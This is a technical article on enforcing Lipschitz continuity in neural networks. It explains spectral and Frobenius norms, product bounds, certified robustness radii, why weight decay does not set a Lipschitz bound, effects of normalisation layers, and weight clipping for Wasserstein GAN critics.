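# Enforcing Lipschitz continuity in neural networks: weight decay, spectral normalisation, gradient penalties and their successors

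## What a Lipschitz constant measures

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who wrote down a version of it in 1864 while studying Fourier series and later used it to work out when a differential equation has exactly one solution. A neural network is also a function, which turns an input such as an image or a sensor reading into a list of numbers. Machine-learning researchers took up the condition because, in many trained networks, a change to the input too small for a person to see produces a large change in those numbers. A small, known limit on the network's rate of change prevents this, but ordinary training doesn't provide one. Since about 2017 researchers have tried to impose one by clipping the weights, penalising steep gradients,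 rescaling weight matrices, building layers that cannot enlarge distances, and changing the optimiser.

The definition needs a way to measure distance. Here it is Euclidean distance, written ‖x − y‖: square the difference in every coordinate, add the squares and take the root. For an image the coordinates are the pixel values. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

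‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y,

and the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L that works. For f(x) = 3x + 2 it is 3. For the sine function it is 1, since the slope of a sine curve never exceeds 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant at all, because its slope grows without limit. On the stretch between −1 and 1, though, the slope of x² stays within 2, so 2 is its local Lipschitz constant there. A global constant covers all inputs, a local one only a region, and the local one is never the larger of the two. Attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind today's language models, resemble x² in having no global constant.

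### Layers, matrices and stretching

A standard network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of numbers b (the bias), and then applies a function, the activation, to each result. Training adjusts W and b. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

How much a layer can enlarge a distance depends mostly on W. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), it sends the input (a, b) to (3a, 4a + 5b). The input (1, 0), of length 1, goes to (3, 4), of length 5, so W stretches that direction by a factor of 5. It also stretches (0, 1) by a factor of 5. But it sends (1, 1), of length √2, to (3, 9), of length √90, which is a factor of √45, or about 6.71. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), a factor of √5, or about 2.24.

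Those last two factors, 6.71 and 2.24, are the largest and smallest that any input direction gives, and they are called the singular values of W. We can find them without guessing the directions by multiplying the transpose of W (the matrix with rows and columns swapped) by W. The result has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It multiplies (1, 1) by 45 and (1, −1) by 5 without turning either, and the singular values are the square roots of 45 and 5.

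The largest singular value, 6.71 here, is the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here √(45 + 5). The Frobenius norm is therefore never smaller than the spectral norm, but it does not determine the spectral norm. The matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) also has a Frobenius norm of 7.07, but its spectral norm is 5 because it stretches every direction by exactly 5. The gap between the two norms can widen as matrices get larger. A 1000×1000 orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths, has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 31.6.

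The Lipschitz constant of the linear part of a layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W. The outputs for x and y are Wx + b and Wy + b, so the bias cancels and their difference is W(x − y). The length of this difference is at most the spectral norm times ‖x − y‖, with equality when x − y points along the direction that W stretches most. A convolution, which slides one small grid of weights across an image, is also linear, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the whole operation, which is not in general that of the grid.

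The activation adds little to a layer's Lipschitz constant. ReLU preserves the difference between two positive numbers, reduces the difference between two negative numbers to zero, and shrinks the difference between numbers of opposite sign, so its constant is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also lists 1 for tanh, and gives 1/4 for the sigmoid, correcting an earlier published figure of 1. Two smooth activations have constants slightly above 1, Swish at about 1.1 and GELU at about 1.13. A careful bound has to include these factors, because 1.13 compounds to more than 4 over twelve layers.

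### The product bound

Suppose one layer can enlarge distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂. Two inputs at distance d are then at most L₁d apart after the first layer and at most L₂L₁d apart after the second. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the Lipschitz constants of its layers. With ReLU activations, this product bound is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. If a layer adds its input to its output, as in residual networks, its factor in the product is at most 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the layer without that addition.

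Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied this to image classifiers. They had just found adversarial examples, images altered almost imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them, and wanted to know how much instability the weights allowed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, they calculated bounds for its eight layers of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Each bound is modest, but their product is about 793,000. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist. They also suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, an idea that later researchers developed in several ways.

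The product of the layers' constants can be far too high because the worst direction for one layer need not be the worst direction for the next. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged (with a ReLU in between, they only zero out negatives), so the true constant is 1. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) also notes that the product need not be the smallest constant for the whole network, even when every factor is the smallest for its layer.

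### The Jacobian

The Lipschitz constant can also be expressed through derivatives. The Jacobian of a network at an input x is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. It approximates how the network responds to small changes around x, so its spectral norm is the steepest slope at x. The Lipschitz constant equals the largest such norm over all inputs (strictly, the supremum, since no single input need attain it). Along the straight line from x to y, each small step changes the output by at most this largest slope times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the slope times the distance from x to y. No smaller constant would work, because there are inputs where the slope is arbitrarily close to the supremum, and a tiny step in the steepest direction there changes the output by nearly the supremum times the length of the step.

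ReLU has no derivative at its kink at zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the Lipschitz constant still equals the largest Jacobian norm if one uses a generalised Jacobian, which at a kink includes the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and their averages. An average never has a larger norm than the largest of the matrices averaged, so one can ignore the kinks when looking for the maximum, as *LipBaB* (2021) also notes. Software can still report the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of writing the function that returns x unchanged as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the deep-learning library PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and so reports a slope of 2 at x = 0. They showed that almost all ReLU networks (all but a set of weights of measure zero) avoid this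 problem.

The constant is hard to compute. A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are switched on, and the number of these patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the constant to within a useful factor when distance is measured by the sum of coordinate changes or by the largest coordinate change.

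### True constant, upper bound, observed slope

The true constant is usually too hard to compute, so researchers report other numbers instead, and treating these as the same thing causes much confusion. A Lipschitz bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the true constant. The product bound is the simplest. An observed slope is the largest ratio of output change to input change, or the largest Jacobian norm, found among the inputs tested. It is at most the true constant, and may be smaller because the function may be steeper at untested inputs.

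The 2×2 matrix above shows all three. Trying only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives an observed slope of 5, the true constant is 6.71, and the Frobenius norm gives a valid upper bound of 7.07. The gap can be much wider in a large network. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives an upper bound of 2,510 for a trained AlexNet, while the largest ratio among the samples was 0.00732, about 340,000 times smaller. The true constant is somewhere between the two. Because neither figure shows where, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses lower and upper bounds together in its experiments.

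Bounding the Lipschitz constant only near a given input gives a tighter result. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, did this by tracking which units stay at zero near the input, and their method scaled to AlexNet and the larger VGG-16. However, a local bound has to be recomputed for every new input.

### From a constant to a certificate

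The most direct use of a Lipschitz bound is to prove that a classifier's answer cannot change under small perturbations. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Call the gap between the highest score and the runner-up the margin, M. Now add a perturbation of length r to the input. The list of scores, taken as a vector, moves by at most Lr. The most efficient way to close the gap is for the top score to fall by some amount s while the runner-up rises by s. That closes 2s of the gap and moves the score vector by √(s² + s²) = √2 s. A movement of length Lr can therefore close at most √2 Lr, and the prediction is safe as long as this is less than M. In other words, no perturbation shorter than

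radius = M / (√2 L)

can change the answer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this in the form now in common use, and the cost of applying it is one ordinary run of the network, provided that L is already known.

For a margin of 3, the radius is 3/1.414, or about 2.1, when L = 1, and about 0.002 when L = 1000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 255 steps, a radius of 2.1 allows every colour value in a 32×32 image to change by nearly ten steps at once, while a radius of 0.002 is too small for even one colour value to change by one step.

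A large margin M does not give a large certified radius if L is also large. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, multiplies both M and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one test image for an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, and for a network with Lipschitz constant 1. The ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100 or so. The network with constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

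The L in the formula must be a proved upper bound. Using an observed slope instead makes the radius too large and invalidates the proof, while a loose bound keeps the proof valid but may make the radius too small to be useful. In a small unregularised network, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 0.012, while the attack they ran needed a median perturbation of 0.97. On a logarithmic scale, rather more than half of that eightyfold gap came from the difference between their bound and the largest slope they could find. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a network that misclassifies an image stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

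Certification is one of several reasons to want a small constant. Wasserstein GANs, a kind of image generator, rely on a second network whose constant must not exceed 1. Engineers who put a network inside a feedback loop, in control or circuit simulation, want each pass around the loop to shrink errors, which it does if the combined map has a constant below 1. Differential privacy hides the influence of any single training example by adding noise, and the amount of noise depends on how large one example's gradient can be. Brau and colleagues describe work that bounds this gradient in advance by limiting the network's constant with respect to its weights instead of its inputs. Others mainly want stable training, since a layer that cannot stretch its inputs much also cannot greatly enlarge the gradients that pass back through it.

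### Encouraging a small constant and guaranteeing one

Some methods lower the constant without enforcing a limit, by adding a penalty to the training loss that the optimiser trades off against accuracy. Brau and colleagues point out that the weights then approach the constraint but need not reach it. Small excesses compound across layers. If a penalty leaves each of 50 layers with a spectral norm of 1.05 instead of 1, the product bound is about 11.5. The bound computed after training is still valid, but its value was not set in advance. A penalty on slopes at sampled inputs gives even less control over the constant, since it acts only on the slopes observed there.

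Other methods bound the constant by construction. They pass the learnable parameters through a fixed formula, such as division by the spectral norm, so that the layer's constant is at most 1 whatever values the parameters take. The optimiser can then update the parameters without constraints.

A guarantee has to cover every part of the network, including batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output using statistics of the training data. At test time it is a linear layer with its own stretching factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared several ways of regularising the weights of a 16-layer residual network and found that the batch normalisation layers cancelled the regularisation's effect on the weight matrices. Their own training method included those layers in the bound and certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. None of the other methods came close.

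## Weight decay and why it does not fix a Lipschitz bound

Weight decay, the most common way to keep a network's weights small, multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every training step. It tends to lower the network's Lipschitz constant, but choosing a decay strength does not set a bound on that constant, which also depends on the data, the depth and the starting weights. Weight decay is still a natural first method to try, because it adds almost no computation and most training recipes already include it.

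### Two forms of decay

Write W for a weight matrix, G for the gradient of the loss with respect to W, η for the learning rate (the step size) and λ for the strength of the decay. Plain gradient descent replaces W with W − ηG. L2 regularisation adds λ/2 times the squared Frobenius norm of W to the loss. The gradient of this extra term is λW, so the step becomes

W ← W − η(G + λW) = (1 − ηλ)W − ηG.

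The second form leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies W directly by 1 − ηλ. The two forms are equivalent under plain gradient descent.

An L2 penalty and weight decay differ under Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the L2 term is in the loss, Adam also divides its gradient, λW, so a weight whose gradients are typically around 0.1 shrinks a hundred times more slowly than an equal weight whose gradients are around 0.001. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW (2019) applies the decay separately from this division, so its decay is called "decoupled". *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (Qi, Wang and Zhang, 2023) describes AdamW as correcting an incorrect form of decay.

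The distinction matters because only direct multiplication shrinks all the singular values of W by the same factor. Adam with an L2 term shrinks some entries more than others, and its effect on the spectral norm depends on which entries have large gradients. From here on, "decay" means direct multiplication.

### The case for decay as a Lipschitz penalty

If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, each step multiplies W by 0.99995. With no gradient from the loss, 10,000 steps multiply it by about 0.61. The 2×2 matrix from the previous section, with singular values 6.71 and 2.24, would end with 4.07 and 1.36. Every layer shrinks, so over ten layers the same 10,000 steps multiply the product bound by 0.61 to the tenth power, or about 0.007. Qi and colleagues list weight decay among the methods that can reduce a network's Lipschitz constant. They say that weight decay and DropPath, which skips layers at random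 during training, both work essentially as contraction mappings, functions that bring points closer together.

The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so limiting the Frobenius norm also limits the spectral norm. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a Frobenius penalty, meant to keep the weight matrices from growing too large, in a training procedure called the Lipschitz-Optimizer. In tests on language models learning artificially scrambled versions of English, the procedure lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3 to 5%. But it also clips the largest singular values directly, twice per step, so the result can't be credited to the Frobenius penalty alone. The clipping would be redundant if the penalty were enough to control the spectral norm.

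Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023), in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, used weight decay to make a diffusion model smoother. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise over many steps, and an error in one step feeds into the next, so a smoother network should accumulate less error. The paper treats weight decay as a standard way to minimise the Lipschitz constant. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, weight decay lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 2.99 to 2.82. A gradient penalty gave 2.80, and adding noise to the network's inputs gave 2.76. The comparison covers only image quality, so it does not show that weight decay lowered the Lipschitz constant or that a lower constant caused the improvement.

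Ning and colleagues cite *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (2022), a paper about networks that represent three-dimensional shapes, for the link between weight decay and Lipschitz continuity. The paper describes its Lipschitz penalty as a variant of weight decay, but the average and maximum squared Jacobian norms across the training data were smaller with this penalty than with ordinary decay. These are observed slopes, so they don't bound the Lipschitz constant, but they are evidence against treating the two penalties as interchangeable.

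Abuduweili and Liu (2024) provide the most direct measurement in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) at four strengths of weight decay, and reported both ordinary and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy here is the share of test images for which interval bound propagation proved that no perturbation of length up to 1 would change the answer. Interval bound propagation passes a range of possible values through each layer instead of a single value.

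| | No decay | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 102.6 | 100.9 | 87.0 | 40.1 |
| Test images classified correctly | 96.5% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
| Test images certified | 58.3% | 59.4% | 67.5% | 84.1% |

The strongest decay cut the Lipschitz constant by 61% and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The resulting constant of 40.1 is still far too large for a useful certificate, because the formula M/(√2 L) then certifies a radius of 1 only when the margin M is at least 57.

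Abuduweili and Liu explain the result by saying that "weight decay serves to minimize the upper bound of the Lipschitz constant". Their derivation uses ‖W‖ for both the penalty and a layer's Lipschitz constant. Those are the same quantity only if the penalty uses the spectral norm, but standard weight decay uses the Frobenius norm.

### Equal penalties, unequal spectral norms

The inequality between the norms has a second half. If r is the rank of W, meaning the number of its singular values that are not zero, then

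spectral norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ √r × spectral norm.

The Frobenius norm therefore determines the spectral norm only to within a factor of √r, which is 31.6 for a full-rank 1000×1000 matrix. The three matrices below all have a Frobenius norm of 31.6, so they have the same L2 penalty.

| 1000×1000 matrix | Spectral norm | Product bound for ten such layers |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 1 | 1 |
| Independent random entries with variance 1/1000 | about 2 | about 1,000 |
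| Every entry equal to 0.0316 (rank one) | 31.6 | 10¹⁵ |

Abuduweili and Liu use a theorem that a large N×n matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation α has a spectral norm of about α(√N + √n). The figure for the random matrix follows from this theorem.

In the rank-one case, ten layers reach the product bound. The matrix stretches a vector most when all its coordinates are equal, and the output then has equal coordinates too, so each layer's output lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU changes nothing as long as the numbers are positive. A change of length 1 in that direction therefore comes out with length 10¹⁵. Ten orthogonal layers with ReLU between them never lengthen a change.

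Forcing the Frobenius norm of every layer below 1 would still give a valid bound, since the spectral norm would then be below 1 too. But the Frobenius norm depends on all the singular values, not just the largest, so this would also rule out every large matrix that preserves lengths. A 1000×1000 matrix with equal singular values and a Frobenius norm of 1 shrinks every input by a factor of 31.6, and ten such layers shrink it by a factor of 10¹⁵.

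Weight decay does not close the gap by itself, because it multiplies all the singular values by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) contrasts it with spectral weight decay, which subtracts a small fraction of only the largest singular value, the one that sets the layer's Lipschitz constant.

### Rescaling the layers

ReLU satisfies ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for any positive number c. We can therefore multiply the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by c and divide the weights of the next layer by c without changing the function the network computes. This rescaling changes the L2 penalty, but the Lipschitz constant stays the same, and so does the product bound, because one spectral norm is multiplied by c and the other is divided by c.

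Suppose two consecutive layers have Frobenius norms of 10 and 0.1, so that the weight decay penalty, the sum of their squares, is 100.01. Dividing the first layer by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 makes both norms 1 and the penalty 2. This cuts the penalty by a factor of 50 without changing the function. During training, weight decay can lower the penalty this way, by evening out the layers, so a falling penalty does not prove that the network is becoming smoother.

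The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means shows what the penalty does control. For two layers with Frobenius norms F₁ and F₂ it gives

F₁² + F₂² ≥ 2F₁F₂,

with equality when F₁ = F₂. So the smallest penalty that rescaling can reach is twice the product of the two norms. For a network of n layers, let S be the sum of all the squared Frobenius norms. The same inequality gives

F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ ≤ (S/n)^(n/2).

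If a network has n weight matrices whose squared entries sum to S, the product of their spectral norms is at most (S/n)^(n/2). With 1-Lipschitz activations, this is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network, and we can compute it from the L2 penalty alone.

The bound is also very loose for most networks. Ten orthogonal 1000×1000 layers have S = 10,000, so the formula gives 1000⁵, or 10¹⁵, for a network whose true constant is at most 1. The rank-one network in the table has the same S and a constant of exactly 10¹⁵, so no better bound is possible from S alone. Because the exponent grows with depth, deeper networks are more sensitive to changes in S. Lowering S by 10% lowers the bound by 41% in a ten-layer network and by 93% in a fifty-layer one.

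### A balance with the loss

If decay acted alone it would drive every weight to zero. In training, the loss gradient pushes the other way, and the weights settle where the two forces balance. For the largest singular value s of a layer, let p be the rate at which the loss gradient pushes it up. Each step changes s by about η(p − λs), so s comes to rest at

s = p/λ.

With λ = 0.0005, a gradient push p of 0.0005 gives a spectral norm p/λ of 1, and a push of 0.005 gives 10. The user chooses λ, but p depends on the data, the other layers and the stage of training. A known ceiling on p would also bound p/λ, but ordinary gradients have no such ceiling. The optimiser Muon limits the size of each update, and *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* points out that combining Muon with weight decay guarantees a bound on the norm.

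The push towards larger weights often persists. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, turns the scores into probabilities and falls as the probability of the correct class rises. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number greater than one lowers the loss further. Without decay, enlarging the weights can therefore always reduce the loss.

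Abuduweili and Liu's measurements show how indirectly weight decay controls the Lipschitz constant. Raising λ tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, lowered the constant by 14%, and raising λ tenfold again lowered it by 54%. If the gradient of the loss had stayed the same, each tenfold increase would have cut every layer's spectral norm by a factor of ten. But as the weights shrink, the loss rises and its gradient opposes the decay more strongly.

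Depth and initialisation mattered as much as λ in their experiments. A three-layer network of the same width had a constant of 89.5, against 102.5 for the four-layer one, so removing a layer lowered the constant about as much as setting λ to 0.001. Tripling the scale of the initial weights raised the four-layer network's constant to 819.6. That network was slightly more accurate than the others, at 97.4%, but its certified accuracy was zero.

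Someone who needs a Lipschitz constant below 10, say, would therefore have to train a network, compute its bound, adjust λ and train again. A hard constraint avoids this search, and *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* constrains the norm of each layer instead of using a penalty.

Weight decay can also lower the Lipschitz constant just by shrinking all the scores, which, as the previous section showed, leaves the certified radius unchanged. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues that the constant matters in training because it affects how the loss distributes penalties over the training examples. A network that cannot freely enlarge its scores has to lower its loss by separating the classes better.

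Certified accuracy does not change when all the scores shrink by the same factor, so it helps to separate the two effects. In Abuduweili and Liu's table it rose from 58.3% to 84.1%, so weight decay did more there than rescale the output. Some of the rise may come from the proof method, because interval bound propagation gives tighter ranges when the weights are small, even if the network is no more robust.

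### Normalisation layers

In many networks, the size of many of the weights doesn't affect the function, although everything so far assumes that it does. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each unit's output over a batch of training examples and divides by the standard deviation. If we double all the weights of the layer before it, the standard deviation doubles and the division cancels the change, so the function depends on the direction of the weight matrix but not its length.

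Decay still affects training, through the learning rate. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, because a given change to the weights now turns them half as far. The step is then half as long and the weights are twice as long, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to η divided by the squared length of the weights, and decay raises it by shortening them. Twan van Laarhoven argued in 2017 that L2 regularisation does not regularise such weights and only alters the effective learning rate.

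We can work out where this ends. A change along the direction of W has no effect on the function, so the gradient is always perpendicular to W, and by Pythagoras every gradient step makes W longer. Let g be the length of the gradient when W has length 1. At length ‖W‖ the gradient has length g/‖W‖, and one step adds η²g²/‖W‖² to the squared length. Decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when

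‖W‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ),

and at that point each step turns W through an angle of about √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 this is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. In this setting λ controls how fast the weights rotate, and the resulting length of W is a by-product of it.

A smaller W does not make the network smoother when a normalisation layer follows it. After training, that layer divides each unit's output by a fixed standard deviation. If training ends with W half as large, the standard deviation is also half as large, and dividing by it cancels the reduction. Tsuzuku and colleagues ran into this cancellation when they compared ways of regularising a residual network. The layer's own gain can also be large. If a unit's output has a standard deviation of only 0.01 over the training data, the layer multiplies any change in that output by 100, including changes caused by unusual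 inputs.

Soleymani, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the Lipschitz constant of a network with normalisation layers can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activations are linear. Their theory predicts that a perturbation that adds a new direction to the input should grow much more than an equally large one that stays within the existing directions. In experiments on two datasets of small greyscale images and on CIFAR-10, the perturbations with new directions caused much sharper drops in accuracy and margin. Weight decay doesn't hold the spectral norms below 1, and even a method that did would not bound the Lipschitz constant of these networks.

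Layer normalisation, which transformers use, rescales the activations of each input using their own mean and standard deviation. It too cancels any change of scale in a weight matrix that comes directly before it. But in many transformers, a layer first adds its output to a running sum, and the normalisation acts on the sum. The size of one matrix relative to the others then still matters, so the argument about effective learning rates applies less cleanly. The rescaling also remains a problem for the bound, because it enlarges small differences between activations more when their spread is smaller. Qi and colleagues count normalisation, along with attention, among the components with large Lipschitz constants.

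### Low-rank weights

Weight decay has the advantage of pushing deep networks towards low rank, which brings the Frobenius and spectral norms closer together. For a matrix of rank r, the Frobenius norm is at most √r times the spectral norm.

The reason is easiest to see in a network without activations, whose n layers multiply the input by a single product matrix. Suppose this product stretches some direction by a factor t. By the same inequality as before, the total squared norm is smallest when each layer contributes an equal factor of t^(1/n), which gives n × t^(2/n). In a single layer, a direction with a gain of 0.01 adds a ten-thousandth as much to the penalty as a direction with a gain of 1. With two layers it adds a hundredth as much, and with ten layers about 40% as much. Weak directions therefore add a lot to the penalty in a deep network, and dropping them removes that penalty with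 little loss of fit.

A second mechanism comes from training on small batches. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank one, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Decay gradually erases the initial weights and older updates, so the matrix comes to consist mostly of recent updates. If ηλ is 0.01 and each batch holds one example, anything older than about 460 steps has shrunk to under 1% of its original size, so apart from that small remainder the matrix has rank at most about 460. With the milder settings used above, where ηλ is 0.00005, the same shrinkage takes about 92,000 steps, which puts no useful limit on the rank of a 1000×1000 matrix.

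When the rank does fall, the Frobenius norm becomes a good estimate of the spectral norm. At rank 4 the two differ by a factor of at most 2 in each layer, or about 1,000 over ten layers, compared with up to 10¹⁵ at full rank. Low rank therefore makes the L2 penalty more informative about the Lipschitz constant, but it does not keep that constant small. Among matrices with the same penalty, rank-one matrices have the largest spectral norm. In the arrangement with the smallest penalty, the directions of neighbouring layers also line up, as they do for the rank-one layers in the table, so the network attains its product bound.

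### How the bound moves during training

A penalty sets no limit on the Lipschitz bound in advance, so the bound can rise during training. Abuduweili and Liu found that the Lipschitz constants of a two-layer and a four-layer network both rose during training. Certified accuracy improved at first and then declined, and they suggest the rising constants may have caused the decline.

Luo, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks*, built a mathematical model of this process. They treat training by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step, as a continuous motion with random jitter. They then calculate how the spectral norm of each layer changes, and hence how the product bound does. Three terms drive the relative change in a layer's spectral norm K:

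dK/K = (drift + noise growth) dt + random fluctuation.

The drift measures how far the average gradient pushes W along the direction that it already stretches most. It equals the push p from the balance argument above, divided by K. The random fluctuation is equally likely to move the norm up or down. The noise growth is never negative, so random changes make the largest stretch bigger on average. For example, adding either 0.1 or −0.1 to the top right entry of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) raises its spectral norm from 1 to √1.01, or about 1.005.

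In the same notation, weight decay adds −λ to the bracket for each layer. The norm stops growing, on average, when drift and noise growth together equal λ. Towards the end of training the average gradient shrinks, and so does the drift, but the noise from random batches remains. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, has a proposition headed "Unbounded Growth Near-Convergence", and without decay the equation does imply continued growth as long as the noise lasts. With decay, the outcome depends on whether λ exceeds the noise growth, which is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. The same λ can therefore hold the bound steady with large batches but not with small ones.

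The noise term alone increases the bound irreversibly, but the bound can fall when the drift is negative. The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues summarises the result as an irreversible increase, which describes only the noise term's effect. In the 2025 experiments, the bound did not always rise steadily, even within the first 50 steps.

To test the model, Luo and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 30,000 steps, or 200 passes through the data. They repeated this with several kinds of regularisation, including weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation, and the predicted curves followed the measured ones closely. However, these curves show the product bound, which can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. The model also assumes that the gradient noise in different layers is uncorrelated.

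Their results on mislabelled data suggest that a low bound is not necessarily a good sign. The bound fell as they randomly corrupted more labels, because contradictory labels weaken the average gradient and therefore the drift. According to the survey, the bound's behaviour with small batches is still poorly understood.

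## Weight clipping and gradient penalties since 2017

Under weight decay, a network's Lipschitz constant depends on the balance between the penalty and the loss. In 2017, a new kind of image generator required a network whose constant stayed near a fixed value throughout training. Researchers first clipped the weights, which bounds the constant very loosely and makes training difficult. They then penalised the network's slope at sampled inputs instead. Networks train much better this way, but the penalty doesn't guarantee a bound.

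### Why a Wasserstein GAN needs a 1-Lipschitz critic

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores images to separate real ones from generated ones. The generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's score, which shows how to change a generated image to improve its score. In the original 2014 design, a discriminator that separates the two sets perfectly gives nearly the same score to every generated image, so the slope is close to zero and the generator has little to learn from.

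*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed training the generator to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions. This distance is the least work, measured as probability mass times distance moved, needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the real data lie evenly along a vertical line and the generated data along a parallel line a distance θ away. The Wasserstein distance is then θ, so it falls steadily as the lines approach. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN in effect minimises, has the same value at every θ except zero, so it gives the generator no direction to move in.

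Finding the cheapest way to move one large set of images onto another is impractical. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality offers another route:

W(P, Q) = max over all 1-Lipschitz f of (average of f over P − average of f over Q).

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a transport plan moves a grain of earth from x to y, then f(x) − f(y) is at most the distance from x to y, because f is 1-Lipschitz. Averaging over all the grains shows that the difference between the two averages of f is at most the average distance the plan moves a grain. This holds for every plan, including the one that minimises that distance. The harder half is that some 1-Lipschitz f makes the difference equal to this minimum.

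Fleuret's lecture handout *Wasserstein GAN* gives a small example. One pile has a quarter of its mass between 1 and 2, a quarter between 3 and 4, and half between 9 and 10. The other is spread evenly between 5 and 7. Turning one pile into the other requires moving the mass at least 3 units on average. The function f(x) = |x − 6| − 1.5 has slope −1 to the left of 6 and slope 1 to the right. It averages 2 over the first pile and −1 over the second, so the difference is also 3.

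In a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), the second network learns this f. Arjovsky and colleagues call it a critic because it no longer classifies anything. Without a Lipschitz limit, the maximum would not exist, since multiplying f by ten multiplies the difference by ten. A limit of K instead of 1 only multiplies the distance by K, so the value of K matters little as long as it stays fixed.

### Clipping the weights

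Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the Lipschitz limit by clipping the critic's weights to the range [−0.01, 0.01] after every update. Every critic that training can reach then has the same Lipschitz bound, which depends only on the architecture and the clipping threshold c. A clipped n × m matrix has a spectral norm of at most c√(nm), which it reaches when every entry equals c.

The limit is loose for the same reason as the bound computed from the L2 penalty. With c = 0.01, ten 1000×1000 layers have a product bound of 10¹⁰ if every entry is 0.01, but only about 0.01 if the signs are random. The same threshold therefore allows critics whose slopes differ by a factor of a trillion. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". With a large c, the weights take a long time to reach their limits, and with a small c, the gradients vanish in a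 deep network. They kept clipping because it was simple and worked well.

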